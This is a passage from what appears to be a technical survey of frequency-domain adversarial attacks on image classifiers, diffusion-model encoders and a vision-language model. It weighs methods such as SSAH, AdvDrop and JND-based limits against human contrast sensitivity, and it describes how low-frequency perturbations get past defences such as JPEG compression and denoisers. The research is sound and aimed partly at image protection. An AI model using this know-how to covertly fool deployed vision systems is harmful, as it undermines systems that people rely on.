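|Δ(u, v)| ≤ λ·t(u, v)

t(u, v) = 255·T(u, v) / ( 2·c(u)·c(v)·(Lmax − Lmin) )

T is the threshold in cd/m² from an older version of Ahumada's formula. The constant c is √(1/8) at index 0 and 1/2 elsewhere, and Lmax − Lmin is the screen's luminance range, here 175 cd/m². The assumed viewing distance of 60 cm and resolution of 31.5 pixels per centimetre give 33 pixels per degree. The attack clips each coefficient of δ to its bound.

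They set λ to 2, so a coefficient may reach twice the threshold in their model. The tightest bound is then 6.3, at indices (1, 3) and (3, 1), which is equivalent to a cosine pattern with an amplitude of 1.6 levels. The loosest is 68.8, at (7, 7), or 17.2 levels. The bounds are also looser for coarse patterns than for middle frequencies. The bound at (0, 1) is 24.5, because this version of the formula lets thresholds rise again at frequencies below the peak of sensitivity. This suits a viewer at 60 cm, but at twice that distance, a coefficient at the (0, 1) bound would be nearly 6 times its threshold by the same formula. The version described earlier, with flat thresholds at low frequencies, avoids this problem.

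The bounds also seem too high for ordinary screens. Deng and Karam treat luminance as proportional to pixel value. On a screen where luminance is proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.3, a small change around mid-grey has about 2.3 times the contrast that their conversion gives. With λ = 2, a coefficient at its bound would be about 4.6 times the threshold.

The attack is universal, meaning that it uses a single δ for every image. Deng and Karam trained it on 10,000 photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. They compared it with an existing universal attack that has a uniform limit of 10 levels. Across six classifiers, this baseline had fooling rates of 55.1% to 86.6%, and the version with per-band bounds on all frequencies had rates of 82.7% to 94.5%. Perturbations computed for ResNet-152 using only middle and high frequencies fooled five classifiers, including ResNet-152,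 at an average rate of 75.0%, compared with 57.2% for the baseline.

Much of this gain may come from allowing larger perturbations. If every coefficient sat at its bound, the root-mean-square change would be 23.5 levels, while the baseline's could not exceed 10. Actual perturbations were smaller, since Deng and Karam found that many middle and high coefficients stayed within their bounds, while low ones often reached theirs. Still, the comparison holds neither the norm nor the measured visibility constant. Deng and Karam call the version without low frequencies nearly imperceptible, but they base this on example images rather than tests with viewers.

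The method uses the same thresholds for every picture, so it is frequency-aware but not frequency-adaptive. A universal perturbation can hardly adapt to individual pictures, because its designer doesn't know which picture it will be added to.

### A penalty on coarse changes

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, set no bound on any frequency. Their attack, SSAH, minimises a loss that includes a cost for changing the coarse content:

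loss = L_SSA + λ·‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₁

Here x′ is the altered image and λ is 0.1. L_SSA makes the classifier's internal features for x′ less similar to those for x and more similar to those of the most dissimilar image in the same batch. The function φ takes a one-level wavelet transform, discards the three arrays of fine detail and rebuilds the image from the coarse one. The attack uses the Haar wavelet, so φ replaces every 2×2 block of pixels with its mean. The penalty adds up how far the mean of each block has moved, and a change that averages to zero in every block, such as a single-pixel checkerboard, adds nothing to it.

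This penalty treats everything that 2×2 averaging removes as invisible. A wave at 0.25 cycles per pixel loses half its energy in the averaging, so the boundary between "coarse" and "fine" is near that frequency. On the monitor described earlier, this is about 10 cycles per degree, where people can still see moderate contrasts. Zooming in fourfold shifts some of the unpenalized patterns to the frequencies people see best.

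Luo and colleagues tested the attack with and without the penalty on ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs:

| Attack | Success | FID | Change in coarse content |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 99.98% | 45.51 | 17.41 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 99.27% | 12.14 | 0.67 |
| SSAH without the penalty | 98.56% | 4.63 | 1.05 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 3.90 | 0.06 |

The penalty limits changes to the coarse content, as intended, and barely lowers the success rate. However, the last column uses the same wavelet reconstruction as the penalty, so it is not independent evidence that the perturbation is harder to see. The column's scale is also uncertain. The source table lists an L2 norm of 54.97 for PGD, but a limit of 8/255 allows at most 12.2 on a 224×224 colour image, the usual input size for ResNet-50. The values may be squared norms, so they can't safely be compared with those in other papers.

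Adding the penalty improves SSAH's FID only from 4.63 to 3.90. Even without the penalty, SSAH has most of its advantage over PGD, because its perturbation is much weaker. PGD was run at 8/255, a far larger budget than is needed to fool an undefended network.

Later attacks have also reduced visibility without limiting frequency. *AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) builds up a perturbation in many small steps, using the mathematics of diffusion models but no generator, and limits it only by an L∞ bound. Li, He and colleagues report 99.9% success over four classifiers with a PSNR of 49.7 dB, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 0.8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

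Such tiny perturbations work less well on classifiers whose training included adversarial examples. In *DASH*, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) report that attacks guided by perceptual measures are often less successful against these robust models. On one such model, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, AdvAD averaged 79.1% success with an SSIM of 0.83, while DASH reached 99.8% and 0.94. DASH mixes the outputs of ordinary norm-limited attacks, including PGD, and learns the mixing weights by optimising both success and SSIM. Its higher SSIM is therefore expected, but DASH achieved it without any limit on frequency.

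### Limits that depend on the image

In their first attack, Wang and colleagues multiply each signed gradient step by the pixel-based JND described earlier, so that the total change stays within

|δ| ≤ α·JND

at every pixel, with α between 2.2 and 2.35 in their main tests. The limit depends on the image but not on the spatial frequency of δ. Under the definitions used here it is therefore not frequency-aware, and so not frequency-adaptive either.

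Their second attack is frequency-adaptive. For every 8×8 block it computes a JND for each DCT coefficient by multiplying a contrast-sensitivity factor by a masking factor, which depends on the block's own coefficients. Each of T steps then changes the image's coefficients X by

X ← X + (β/T)·JND ∘ G

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X. Wang and colleagues present the JND as a bound, but this update only uses it as a weight. The total change also depends on β and on the size of the gradient, so a coefficient can end up well over its threshold.

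They computed perturbations on one Inception network and measured how often these fooled six others. The baselines were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a version that accumulates the gradient over several steps (MIM) and one that also transforms the input at random (DIM), all with a uniform limit of 14 levels. They then set α and β so that the average success rates roughly matched. Ten volunteers saw each altered picture together with its original for two seconds and scored it from 1 (bad) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion).

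| Baseline attack | Uniform limit: success, rating | Pixel JND: success, rating | DCT JND: success, rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.8%, 1.79 | 27.8%, 2.88 | 29.8%, 3.79 |
| MIM | 38.6%, 2.12 | 38.8%, 3.17 | 39.5%, 3.80 |
| DIM | 49.5%, 2.15 | 50.3%, 3.15 | 50.5%, 3.58 |

This is better evidence for premise 1 than the other classifier studies offer, because it compares attacks of similar strength and uses people's ratings of the images. Limits that depend on frequency did clearly better than limits that depend only on position. But the ratings were still below 4 ("slight" distortion), and viewers might have given lower ratings if they had had more than two seconds to look.

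With DIM as the baseline, the DCT version made the perturbation less visible without lowering the average success rate, but the results differed between models. Success fell by 11 to 13 percentage points on all three normally trained networks, for example from 73.6% to 60.5% on Inception-v4. On all three adversarially trained networks, it rose from about 32% to between 43% and 49%. The frequencies a model responds to evidently depend on its training.

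A more recent approach takes the limits from the spectrum of the picture and does without a model of the eye. Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published it in *IEEE Access* in December 2025 as IFAP, short for input-frequency adaptive adversarial perturbation. As their university explains in an announcement, Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradients and then shapes it in the DCT domain, so that its whole spectrum follows an envelope derived from the input image. In general form, such a constraint is

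|Δ(u, v)| ≤ ρ·E(u, v)

where E is a smooth curve through the sizes of the image's own coefficients and ρ sets the strength. A picture with strong fine detail gets a fine perturbation, and a smooth picture gets a smooth one, which makes the method frequency-adaptive.

Making δ proportional to the image's spectrum keeps it hidden only if masking grows in proportion to the strength of the image's detail. The masking measurements described earlier show much slower growth, so as detail gets stronger, the limit on δ rises faster than masking does. Photographs usually have most of their energy at low frequencies, so IFAP probably puts most of δ there, where SSAH penalises it. The two methods' assumptions about where changes are hardest to see can't both be correct unless the low-frequency part of IFAP's perturbation is very weak or very smooth.

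Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, general objects, and textures such as terrain and fabric. According to the announcement, which gives no figures, IFAP outperformed existing methods in structural and textural similarity, fooled a range of architectures, and better resisted JPEG compression and blurring. One of their measures, Freq_Cossim, is the cosine similarity between the spectral profiles of the noise and the image, which is the same match that IFAP enforces. Cosine similarity also ignores amplitude, so a perturbation gets the same score even if it is made ten times stronger and plainly visible.

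### AdvDrop

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDrop*, fool a classifier by removing detail from the picture. They take the DCT of each 8×8 block, round every coefficient X to the nearest multiple of a step q, and transform back:

X′ = q·round(X / q)

JPEG does the same with fixed steps. AdvDrop learns the steps, one for each frequency, by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. Each step q starts at 1 and may grow by at most ε, which here limits the steps rather than the pixels. Because rounding has no useful gradient, the method replaces it with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during the attack until it is almost a staircase.

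Rounding never changes a coefficient by more than its own size or by more than q/2, whichever is smaller. A coefficient of zero stays zero, so AdvDrop cannot add texture to a flat area. Its limits therefore depend on both the frequency and the image, and in that sense it is frequency-adaptive, although it contains no model of masking. Rounding can also strengthen detail, because a coefficient of 0.6q rounds up to q.

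Duan and colleagues tested AdvDrop on 2,000 photographs against ResNet-50 and report success rates of 98.55%, 99.85% and 100% for ε of 20, 60 and 100. With ε at 100, the image files shrank by 36% on average. By LPIPS, which they used to measure visibility, their images were closer to the originals than PGD's. In tests by Luo and colleagues, AdvDrop had an FID of 11.28, which was much lower, and so better, than PGD's but almost three times SSAH's.

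*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) criticises AdvDrop because a picture has only so much detail to remove, so the attack can make a classifier wrong but can hardly raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. A protector using this approach would also have to publish a picture with some of its texture missing.

### How signs and clipping put energy back

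Later steps in an attack can break a frequency limit. Standard attacks take the sign of the gradient and clip the result in pixel space. Both operations are non-linear, so they can reintroduce frequencies that the mask has just removed.

Take a row of pixels and a mask that allows only frequencies of 0.25 cycles per pixel and above. Suppose that the gradient, after masking, is the repeating pattern

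3, −1, −1, −1, 3, −1, −1, −1, …

Its mean is zero, and it contains only waves at 0.25 and 0.5 cycles per pixel, so it respects the mask. A signed step with ε = 8 turns it into

8, −8, −8, −8, 8, −8, −8, −8, …

The mean is now −4, so the row becomes 4 levels darker on average, and a quarter of the energy of δ is at frequency zero, which the mask excludes. If the pattern has the opposite sign elsewhere in the picture, that part becomes lighter, and the darker and lighter areas form coarse blotches.

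Clipping has a similar effect, even when the sign function isn't used. The step 12, −4, −4, −4 has a mean of zero, but clipping it to ±8 gives 8, −4, −4, −4, which has a mean of −1. Clipping to the valid range of pixel values can have a larger effect. Pixel values in a pure white area cannot increase, so the same step becomes 0, −4, −4, −4. Its mean is −3, and three quarters of its energy is at the excluded frequency.

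One remedy is to apply the mask again at the end. For the signed step, this subtracts the mean and gives 12, −4, −4, −4, which has the right frequencies but exceeds the limit of 8. Alternating the mask and the clip leads to 8, −2.67, −2.67, −2.67, which satisfies both constraints. (For this pattern, scaling the masked step down by a third gives the same answer.) The resulting attack is weaker. In the linear approximation, it raises the loss by 32 units for every four pixels, compared with 48 for the signed step.

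The alternative is to perturb the DCT coefficients directly. Deng and Karam clip each coefficient to its own bound, and setting the bounds in a band to zero keeps the perturbation out of that band. Wang and colleagues take the sign of the gradient in their pixel version but not in their DCT version, so the DCT step preserves their frequency weights. An attack can still use signs in the DCT domain if it multiplies the sign of each coefficient's gradient by that coefficient's bound, because this doesn't move energy between coefficients. DCT-Shield, the protection method that works inside the JPEG pipeline, also changes coefficients directly.

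None of this prevents the final clip to 0–255. SSAH avoids that clip by writing each pixel as x′ = (tanh r + 1)/2 and optimising r, which keeps x′ between 0 and 1. Like clipping, tanh is non-linear, but SSAH computes its penalty on the finished x′, so any coarse change that tanh introduces adds to the loss.

Saving an image as an 8-bit file adds another non-linear step, rounding. Li and colleagues note that rounding erases any change smaller than half a level. A faint, smooth gradient of 0.4 levels disappears, and one of 1.4 levels turns into a staircase with edges that the designer did not intend. The extreme version of their method, AdvAD-X, makes changes so small that they give the classifier the image as unrounded numbers. This is possible in a laboratory, but not for a protector who posts an ordinary image file.

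### A clear sky and dense foliage

A photograph of trees against a clear sky is a hard test for any of these constraints, because the leaves can hide a perturbation that would be easy to see in the sky.

| Constraint | Frequency-adaptive? | Clear sky | Dense foliage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask that keeps fine detail | no | fine grain, visible on many screens | wastes room in the excluded bands |
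| Per-band bounds | no | several times over threshold at λ = 2 | about right |
| Low-frequency penalty | no | fine grain costs nothing | no extra allowance |
| Pixel JND map | no | smaller changes, but of any frequency | large changes |
| DCT JND | yes | close to the unmasked threshold, before scaling by β | larger changes |
| Spectral envelope | yes | depends on where the spectrum comes from | large changes |
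| AdvDrop | yes | steps between blocks | some texture disappears |

A fixed mask doesn't keep a perturbation hidden in the sky once the amplitude is large enough to have an effect. At an amplitude of 8 levels, even the finest horizontal pattern in an 8×8 block is easy to see on the monitor described earlier. The same mask is too strict in the foliage, because leaves could also hide changes at middle frequencies.

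The per-band bounds suit textured areas but not smooth ones. At index (4, 4), Deng and Karam's bound is 16. On a screen with a gamma of 2.3, the threshold on a uniform mid-grey background is about 3.5, so in a smooth sky of that brightness the bound is 4.6 times the threshold. If a leafy block has a coefficient of 50 at the same index, Watson's masking rule raises the threshold to between 10 and 22, depending on the masking exponent, and a change of 16 might just pass unnoticed.

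Luo and colleagues' penalty is the same for a given δ on a sky as on leaves, because φ is linear and φ(x′) − φ(x) therefore equals φ(δ). Yet they motivate the penalty with a similar contrast, between a smooth background and dense bubbles that hide perturbations better. Their images do show SSAH's perturbation concentrated at edges and in textures, probably because the classifier responds to fine changes there.

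The pixel JND map allows a change of 4.2 levels in a sky with a local mean of 180, before Wang and colleagues multiply it by α. This is far less than it allows in leaves, but the attack can still use all of it on a pattern at the frequency the eye is most sensitive to. At that frequency, an amplitude of 4.2 levels is a contrast of about 5%, roughly nine times the threshold. The DCT version prevents this with a separate, low limit for that frequency. This may be why viewers preferred it so clearly, especially as Wang and colleagues found that the baseline's distortions were most noticeable in smooth regions.

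The effect of a spectral envelope depends on which area of the image is used to compute the spectrum. If the spectrum comes from a whole photograph of leaves against the sky, the leaves determine the envelope, and the constraint permits leaf-like grain across the sky. Computing a separate envelope for each small block would prevent this.

AdvDrop has the reverse problem. It can round the gradual change in brightness from the horizon upwards into steps, but it can't add grain to a flat sky. With q at 21, the maximum for ε = 20, neighbouring blocks can differ by steps of 2.6 levels. With q at 101, the steps reach 12.6 levels and the sky breaks up into visible squares.

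Even the block-based JND allows too much change in the sky next to a branch. A block that is half leaves and half sky has large DCT coefficients, which raise the limits for the whole block. Each DCT pattern covers all 64 pixels, so the extra change also appears in the sky half. JPEG produces the same kind of noise around sharp edges at low quality settings. Smaller blocks would confine the change to a smaller area, but they separate frequencies less finely. Combining the DCT limits with a pixel map would suppress the change in the sky, but cutting δ off at the edge of the branch is another pixel-space operation that spreads energy to other frequencies.

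## Which frequencies change a model's output

According to premise 2, models respond to changes in the frequency bands where people notice little. Some papers claim that models rely on fine detail that people ignore, so high-frequency changes are enough to fool them. Others claim that coarse, low-frequency changes work better, because attackers find them with fewer attempts and they carry over to other models and get past defences. Most of the tests used image classifiers.

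### What a band limit costs an attacker

How useful a band is depends partly on what the attacker knows. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and g_B the part of it that lies in a frequency band B. If δ must stay in that band and its L2 norm may not exceed ρ, the loss can rise by at most about

ρ·‖g_B‖

as long as it behaves roughly linearly. An attacker who cannot compute gradients and tries random perturbations within the band typically changes the loss by only

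ρ·‖g_B‖ / √n_B

where n_B is the number of coefficients in the band. With gradients, a band limit never helps in this approximation, because every extra coefficient can only increase ‖g_B‖. Without them, a narrow band can be much better than the full spectrum if its coefficients have large gradients.

### Low-frequency attacks on classifiers

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) studies attackers who can only send images to a model and read its outputs. It uses the DCT of the whole image and restricts changes to the lowest fraction r of the frequencies in each direction. With r = 1/8, an attacker can change only 1/64 of the coefficients, all below about 1/16 of a cycle per pixel along rows and columns.

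Random noise of a fixed norm fooled the classifier ResNet-50 most often when r was around 1/8, and least often when the noise covered all frequencies. Guo and colleagues then added the frequency restriction to two existing attacks. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, using only the predicted label. To get within a root-mean-square change of 8 levels, it needed a median of 4,020 queries without the restriction and 1,128 with it. Part of this reduction is unrelated to frequency, because the modified attack also makes one query per step instead of two. The other attack estimates gradients from the model's scores and targets a particular wrong label. Its median fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444 with r = 1/2.

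When the attacker could compute gradients, the restriction to low frequencies made the perturbation larger. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time with r = 1/8, but the mean squared change was 2.5 times as large as without the restriction. "More efficient" in this work therefore refers to the number of queries, not the size of the change. In the linear approximation, the 2.5-fold increase means that the lowest 1/64 of the coefficients contained about 40% of the gradient's energy (its squared norm). The restricted attack could not use the other 60%, so it needed a larger perturbation. Random noise in the low-frequency band should still be about √(0.4 × 64) ≈ 5 times as effective as random noise of the same norm over the whole spectrum.

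Query attacks still use low-frequency noise. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), for example, samples its noise from the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, or 6.25% of the coefficients.

The low-frequency boundary attack also got past two simple defences, JPEG compression at quality 75 and a reduction to 3 bits per colour value. It reached an average change of about 8 levels after 30,000 queries, without knowledge of the defence. The original boundary attack made no progress against either defence.

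These results don't show whether low frequencies are special or whether any smaller search space would work as well. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this with four masks that kept the same number of frequency coefficients: the lowest, the highest, a middle group or a random selection. They attacked 1,000 images from a 2017 competition, limiting the perturbation to 16/255 in attacks where any wrong label counted as success. The low-frequency mask outperformed the other three throughout, so a smaller search space can't fully explain its advantage.

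Whether it also beat an attack with no mask depended on the target:

- Against NasNet, a classifier with ordinary training, the unrestricted attack did better. The low-frequency mask also didn't help perturbations transfer between ordinarily trained models.
- Against an adversarially trained classifier, the mask helped when the attack took a single step or aimed for a particular label. It gave no advantage when the attack took ten steps towards any wrong label.
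- Against the competition's four best defences, it won by a wide margin. These defences placed a denoiser, random resizing, geometric transformations or a median filter in front of the adversarially trained network, and this preprocessing gave almost no extra protection from low-frequency perturbations.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences mainly reduced vulnerability to perturbations outside the low frequencies. They suggest that adversarial training may rarely produce low-frequency examples, but leave open whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is also inherently harder to achieve.

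The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Against an adversarially trained model, the success rate fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 37.0% with the lowest 8×8 coefficients and 26.5% with the lowest 4×4.

"Low frequency" also means different things in these experiments. Sharma and colleagues' main mask keeps 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, up to 0.21 cycles per pixel. On the desktop monitor from the earlier example, that is 8.5 cycles per degree, well past the peak of human sensitivity. Guo and colleagues' band at r = 1/8 ends at 2.5 cycles per degree on the same monitor. A perturbation could therefore count as "low-frequency" in one paper and fall mostly in the middle band of another.

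### How data and training change the answer

Dong Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, mapped a model's sensitivity across the spectrum by adding one Fourier wave at a time to test images and recording how often the model made mistakes. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, summarise the results as showing that adversarial perturbations are not confined to high frequencies. Adversarially trained models are more sensitive to low frequencies and remain vulnerable there, and training on images with added low-frequency noise did not necessarily fix this. Yin and colleagues suspected that photographs contain so much of their information at low frequencies that a model can hardly learn to ignore changes there.

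Bernhard and colleagues repeated the wave test on two sets of small images. A model trained on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while one trained on SVHN, a set of house numbers, was sensitive to low frequencies but not high ones.

They then tried to make models more robust by controlling which frequencies they rely on. This constraint applies to the model in training and puts no limit on δ. With f(x) as the model's output scores, the training loss is

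classification loss + λ₁·‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖² + λ₂·‖f(x) − f(x_high)‖²

where x_low and x_high are versions of the image that keep only low or only high frequencies. The first penalty pushes the model to give the same answer when fine detail is missing, and the second does so when coarse content is missing. The table gives the best accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.03, or about 8/255:

| Images | Network | One penalty | Both penalties |
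|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | VGG type | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Small ImageNet, ten broad classes | MobileNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

The same low-frequency penalty gave 41% accuracy under attack on house numbers (SVHN) and 0% on the other two image sets. Bernhard and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the information that identifies a digit is mostly coarse. But each set also had its own network architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A better test kept the CIFAR-10 network and removed high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under attack then rose from 0% to at most 11%, which supports their explanation but accounts for only part of the gap. The filter's cutoff also mattered, since a low-pass filter that kept more detail brought accuracy under attack on SVHN back to 0%.

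Which penalty helped depended on whether adversarial training was used. On CIFAR-10, a high-frequency penalty alone gave no robustness. Combined with adversarial training, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.55 to 0.60 without reducing accuracy on unperturbed images.

The frequencies in the perturbations depended on the model attacked. Perturbations against the ordinary CIFAR-10 model spread almost evenly over the spectrum, while those against a model trained on blurred images were mostly low-frequency. Perturbations computed on models trained only on fine detail transferred less well to ordinary models as the band of frequencies used in training narrowed. This counts against the claim that high-frequency changes suffice to fool a model, although transfer is a harder test than a direct attack.

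These findings partly reconcile the two claims. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way on varied photographs respond to all spatial frequencies, so both fine and coarse changes work. Adversarial training and denoising weaken the response to fine changes more than to coarse ones, which makes low-frequency attacks look unusually strong against defended models. Low frequencies also help attackers who lack access to the model's gradients, because they can search a small space in which each coefficient has a large effect.

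None of these experiments compares bands at equal visibility, however. They fix the norm of δ or minimise it.

### Models that output images or text

A network that outputs an image has to use more of its input than a classifier, which can discard any detail that doesn't affect the label. Which part of the input the network uses depends on its task. In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked 16 networks that colour, deblur, denoise, enlarge or translate images, generally limiting the perturbation to 8/255. They scored vulnerability as the PSNR between the original and altered inputs divided by the PSNR between the two outputs. Random noise scores close to 1 because it damages the input and output about equally, and higher scores mean that the network amplifies the change.

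Choi and colleagues then restricted δ to the lowest or highest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, so each band contained 1/16 of the coefficients. The deblurring network was more vulnerable to the low band, and the networks that enlarge images (super-resolution) were more vulnerable to the high band. Choi and colleagues attribute this difference to what each network has learned to do. Deblurring reconstructs missing detail from coarse content, so errors in the coarse content grow. Super-resolution infers new texture from the finest detail in the input and passes coarse content through almost unchanged.

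The super-resolution result best supports premise 2 among these tests. The high band contains only patterns that are fine both horizontally and vertically, which are among the hardest for people to see. An attack on EDSR, a super-resolution network, worked in both bands, but the low-frequency version spoiled the output only by visibly damaging the input. The denoising networks mostly resisted attack, as one would expect of models that learn to remove small irregularities.

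Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, also respond to fine changes. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, added noise to selected Fourier coefficients, queried the model, and kept whichever candidate moved its answer furthest in the desired direction. They used the outermost 15% of the frequency range to change how real an image seemed to the model, on a scale from 0 to 10. To change captions they used a narrow band in the middle, only 2% of the range wide. They measured the change in a caption as 1 minus the cosine similarity between embeddings of the old and new text. The averages for one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, were:

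| Band | Realism score, real images | Realism score, generated images | Caption change, real images | Caption change, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.38 | 6.59 | – | – |
| Middle | 8.01 | 6.61 | 0.168 | 0.150 |
| High | 7.76 | 6.87 | 0.133 | 0.091 |

Vice and colleagues take this as evidence that high frequencies matter more for judging realism and middle frequencies more for captions. The design can't establish that, because they chose the high-band noise for its effect on realism and the middle-band noise for its effect on captions. Each type of noise would probably have done best at its own task even if the model were equally sensitive to both bands. In the table, changes in either band affect the output, although the average shifts in realism are small. Vice and colleagues left out low frequencies because changes there were too visible.

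### What an eightfold-smaller latent can retain

In a latent diffusion model, δ affects the output only if it changes the latent, which in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one value for every 48 in the image. For small changes to an image, the encoder is approximately linear, so it can respond to at most 1/48 of the independent directions in which the image can change. Most of the energy in random noise falls in the other directions, but an optimised perturbation can concentrate its energy in those that change the latent.

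This calculation doesn't show which frequencies those directions contain. The latent has one cell for every 8 pixels along each side, so variation from cell to cell can only reproduce image patterns up to 1/16 of a cycle per pixel. If the encoder only averaged each 8×8 block, a single-pixel checkerboard would disappear.

A learned encoder can preserve some information about finer patterns by converting them to lower frequencies. For example, if a row of changes is 8, −8, 8, −8, a filter that subtracts the second value in each pair from the first outputs 16, 16, which turns a pattern of the highest possible frequency into a constant. Fine grain across a sky could similarly shift one latent channel evenly over the whole area, and the denoising network would receive it as a coarse change.

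Training probably favours low frequencies, because they contain most of the energy in photographs and the encoder has only four values for each 8×8 block. But Rombach and colleagues also trained their autoencoder with losses that penalise blurred output, so the encoder must also keep some information about texture. It may keep the type and strength of a texture but lose the position of each line. If so, a fine δ would work best by making one texture resemble another. These are inferences from the autoencoder's design.

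Fewer studies measure this directly. In *SimAC*, a method for protecting photographs of faces, Feifei Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how the denoising network's use of frequencies varies with the amount of noise. They found that steps with little noise contribute much more to the perturbation than steps with a lot. This makes sense, since heavy noise obscures weak detail first. The finding covers only the denoising network, not how strongly the encoder responds to each frequency band.

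Later work also reveals little about the encoder itself. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation*, trained a network called WaveGuard to compute perturbations for the encoder attack on Stable Diffusion. WaveGuard splits its own internal features into coarse and fine parts with a wavelet transform and passes them along separate routes. Gao and colleagues removed each route in turn and measured how closely a model fine-tuned on the protected images imitated an artist's style. The similarity score was 0.830 without protection and 0.640 with the full WaveGuard. Removing either route weakened the protection, raising the score to 0.694 without the coarse route and 0.704 without the fine one.

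Gao and colleagues removed parts of the network that computes δ, but did not remove frequencies from δ itself. WaveGuard without its fine route can still produce fine perturbations, so this result doesn't show that the encoder responds to both bands with a slight preference for fine detail. A direct test would limit δ to one band at a time, at equal norm and again at equal visibility, and measure how far the latent moves.

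In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi and colleagues computed a single perturbation per network to apply to all images, and the perturbations for picture-to-picture networks had a finer grain than those for classifiers. The researchers suggest this is because classifiers shrink their internal features and most picture-to-picture networks don't. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks its features too, so it may, like a classifier, respond more to coarse patterns, though this evidence is weak.

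### Where tolerance and response conflict

The frequency band that gives an attacker the most effect for a given norm is often one that people see well. Sharma and colleagues found their low-frequency perturbations perceptible at 16/255. Guo and colleagues reported no visible difference in their example images for an undefended model, but Deng and Karam considered Guo and colleagues' perturbations easy to see. Sharma and colleagues also considered unrestricted perturbations at 16/255 imperceptible, which seems too generous because volunteers in the JND study rated uniform-norm attacks at 14 levels only about 2 out of 5.

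The two sides can be put on one scale. Suppose that a coefficient k has a visibility threshold tₖ and that the total visibility of δ is

V = √( Σ (Δₖ/tₖ)² )

This is simpler than the fourth-power rule described earlier, but it has a convenient solution. At a fixed V, the largest possible rise in the loss is about

V·√( Σ tₖ²·gₖ² )

So each band contributes its gradient energy multiplied by the square of its threshold. On the desktop monitor, the finest horizontal pattern in an 8×8 block has a threshold about 3.6 times the lowest, so its weight is about 13. This makes it a better place for δ than a pattern at peak sensitivity, unless the model's gradient energy there is more than 13 times lower. On the phone, the weight rises to about 1,250. A fourfold zoom on the monitor reduces it to 1, which removes the advantage.

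For ResNet-50 with ordinary training, these weights probably favour fine perturbations, since about 60% of the gradient's energy lay above Guo and colleagues' low band. The finest patterns may account for only a small share of that 60%, so middle frequencies could still be the best compromise. Defended classifiers respond much less to fine changes, so they are harder to attack this way. For Stable Diffusion's encoder, the best frequencies depend on how quickly its response falls between 1/16 and 1/2 of a cycle per pixel. If it falls faster than the eye's, the best perturbation will be visible to people.

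## Brightness and colour channels

Colour might ease this conflict. People see fine colour patterns much less well than fine brightness patterns, so a perturbation made only of colour differences could be somewhat coarser and still stay hidden, and an encoder is more likely to keep coarser patterns. This could fail if models respond less to colour than to brightness, or because JPEG, which relies on the same limit of human vision, stores colour at reduced resolution.

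### Sensitivity to colour patterns

Researchers measure colour vision on its own with isoluminant gratings, whose bars differ in colour but not in luminance. Mullen (1985), in *The contrast sensitivity of human colour vision*, made them by adding two single-colour gratings, such as red and green, so that the bright bars of one fell on the dark bars of the other. She corrected for chromatic aberration, in which the eye's lens focuses colours at different distances, because it can turn a fine colour pattern into a brightness pattern. To balance the two colours, she looked for the intensity ratio at which sensitivity to the colour grating differed most from sensitivity to a plain brightness grating.

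The colour CSFs are low-pass. Sensitivity to red-green and blue-yellow gratings does not decline at low frequencies, even below 0.1 cycles per degree. Both curves end at 11 or 12 cycles per degree, compared with about 60 for brightness. Mullen also found that people are more sensitive to colour gratings than to brightness gratings below 0.5 cycles per degree, and less sensitive above it.

For colour, premise 1 therefore holds for fine patterns but not for broad patches. On a monitor with 40 image pixels per degree, the curves cross at one cycle every 80 pixels, and people can't see colour patterns finer than about one cycle every 3.5 pixels. Low sensitivity helps hide a smooth change in brightness across a sky, but not a smooth change in tint.

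Other measurements show a curve of the same shape. McKeefry, Murray and Kulikowski (2001) found low-pass sensitivity along every colour axis they tested. In the first experiments in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, sensitivity peaked at the lowest frequency measured for both red-green and yellow-violet patterns.

The upper limit is less certain. *Chromatic spatial contrast sensitivity estimated by visual evoked cortical potential and psychophysics*, which bases its thresholds partly on the brain's electrical responses, reports sensitivity that matches Mullen's curve up to 2 or 3 cycles per degree but is higher from 4 upwards. One possible explanation is that the colour gratings also varied in brightness. Such variation is likely on ordinary screens, which are not corrected for the viewer's eye. Mullen also found that the balance needed to match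 the two colours in brightness changes with spatial frequency, so a conversion with fixed weights cannot make every colour pattern isoluminant.

### Luma, luminance and CIELAB

Image software adds another leak, because luma is not luminance. On the usual sRGB screen, luminance is proportional to

0.2126r + 0.7152g + 0.0722b

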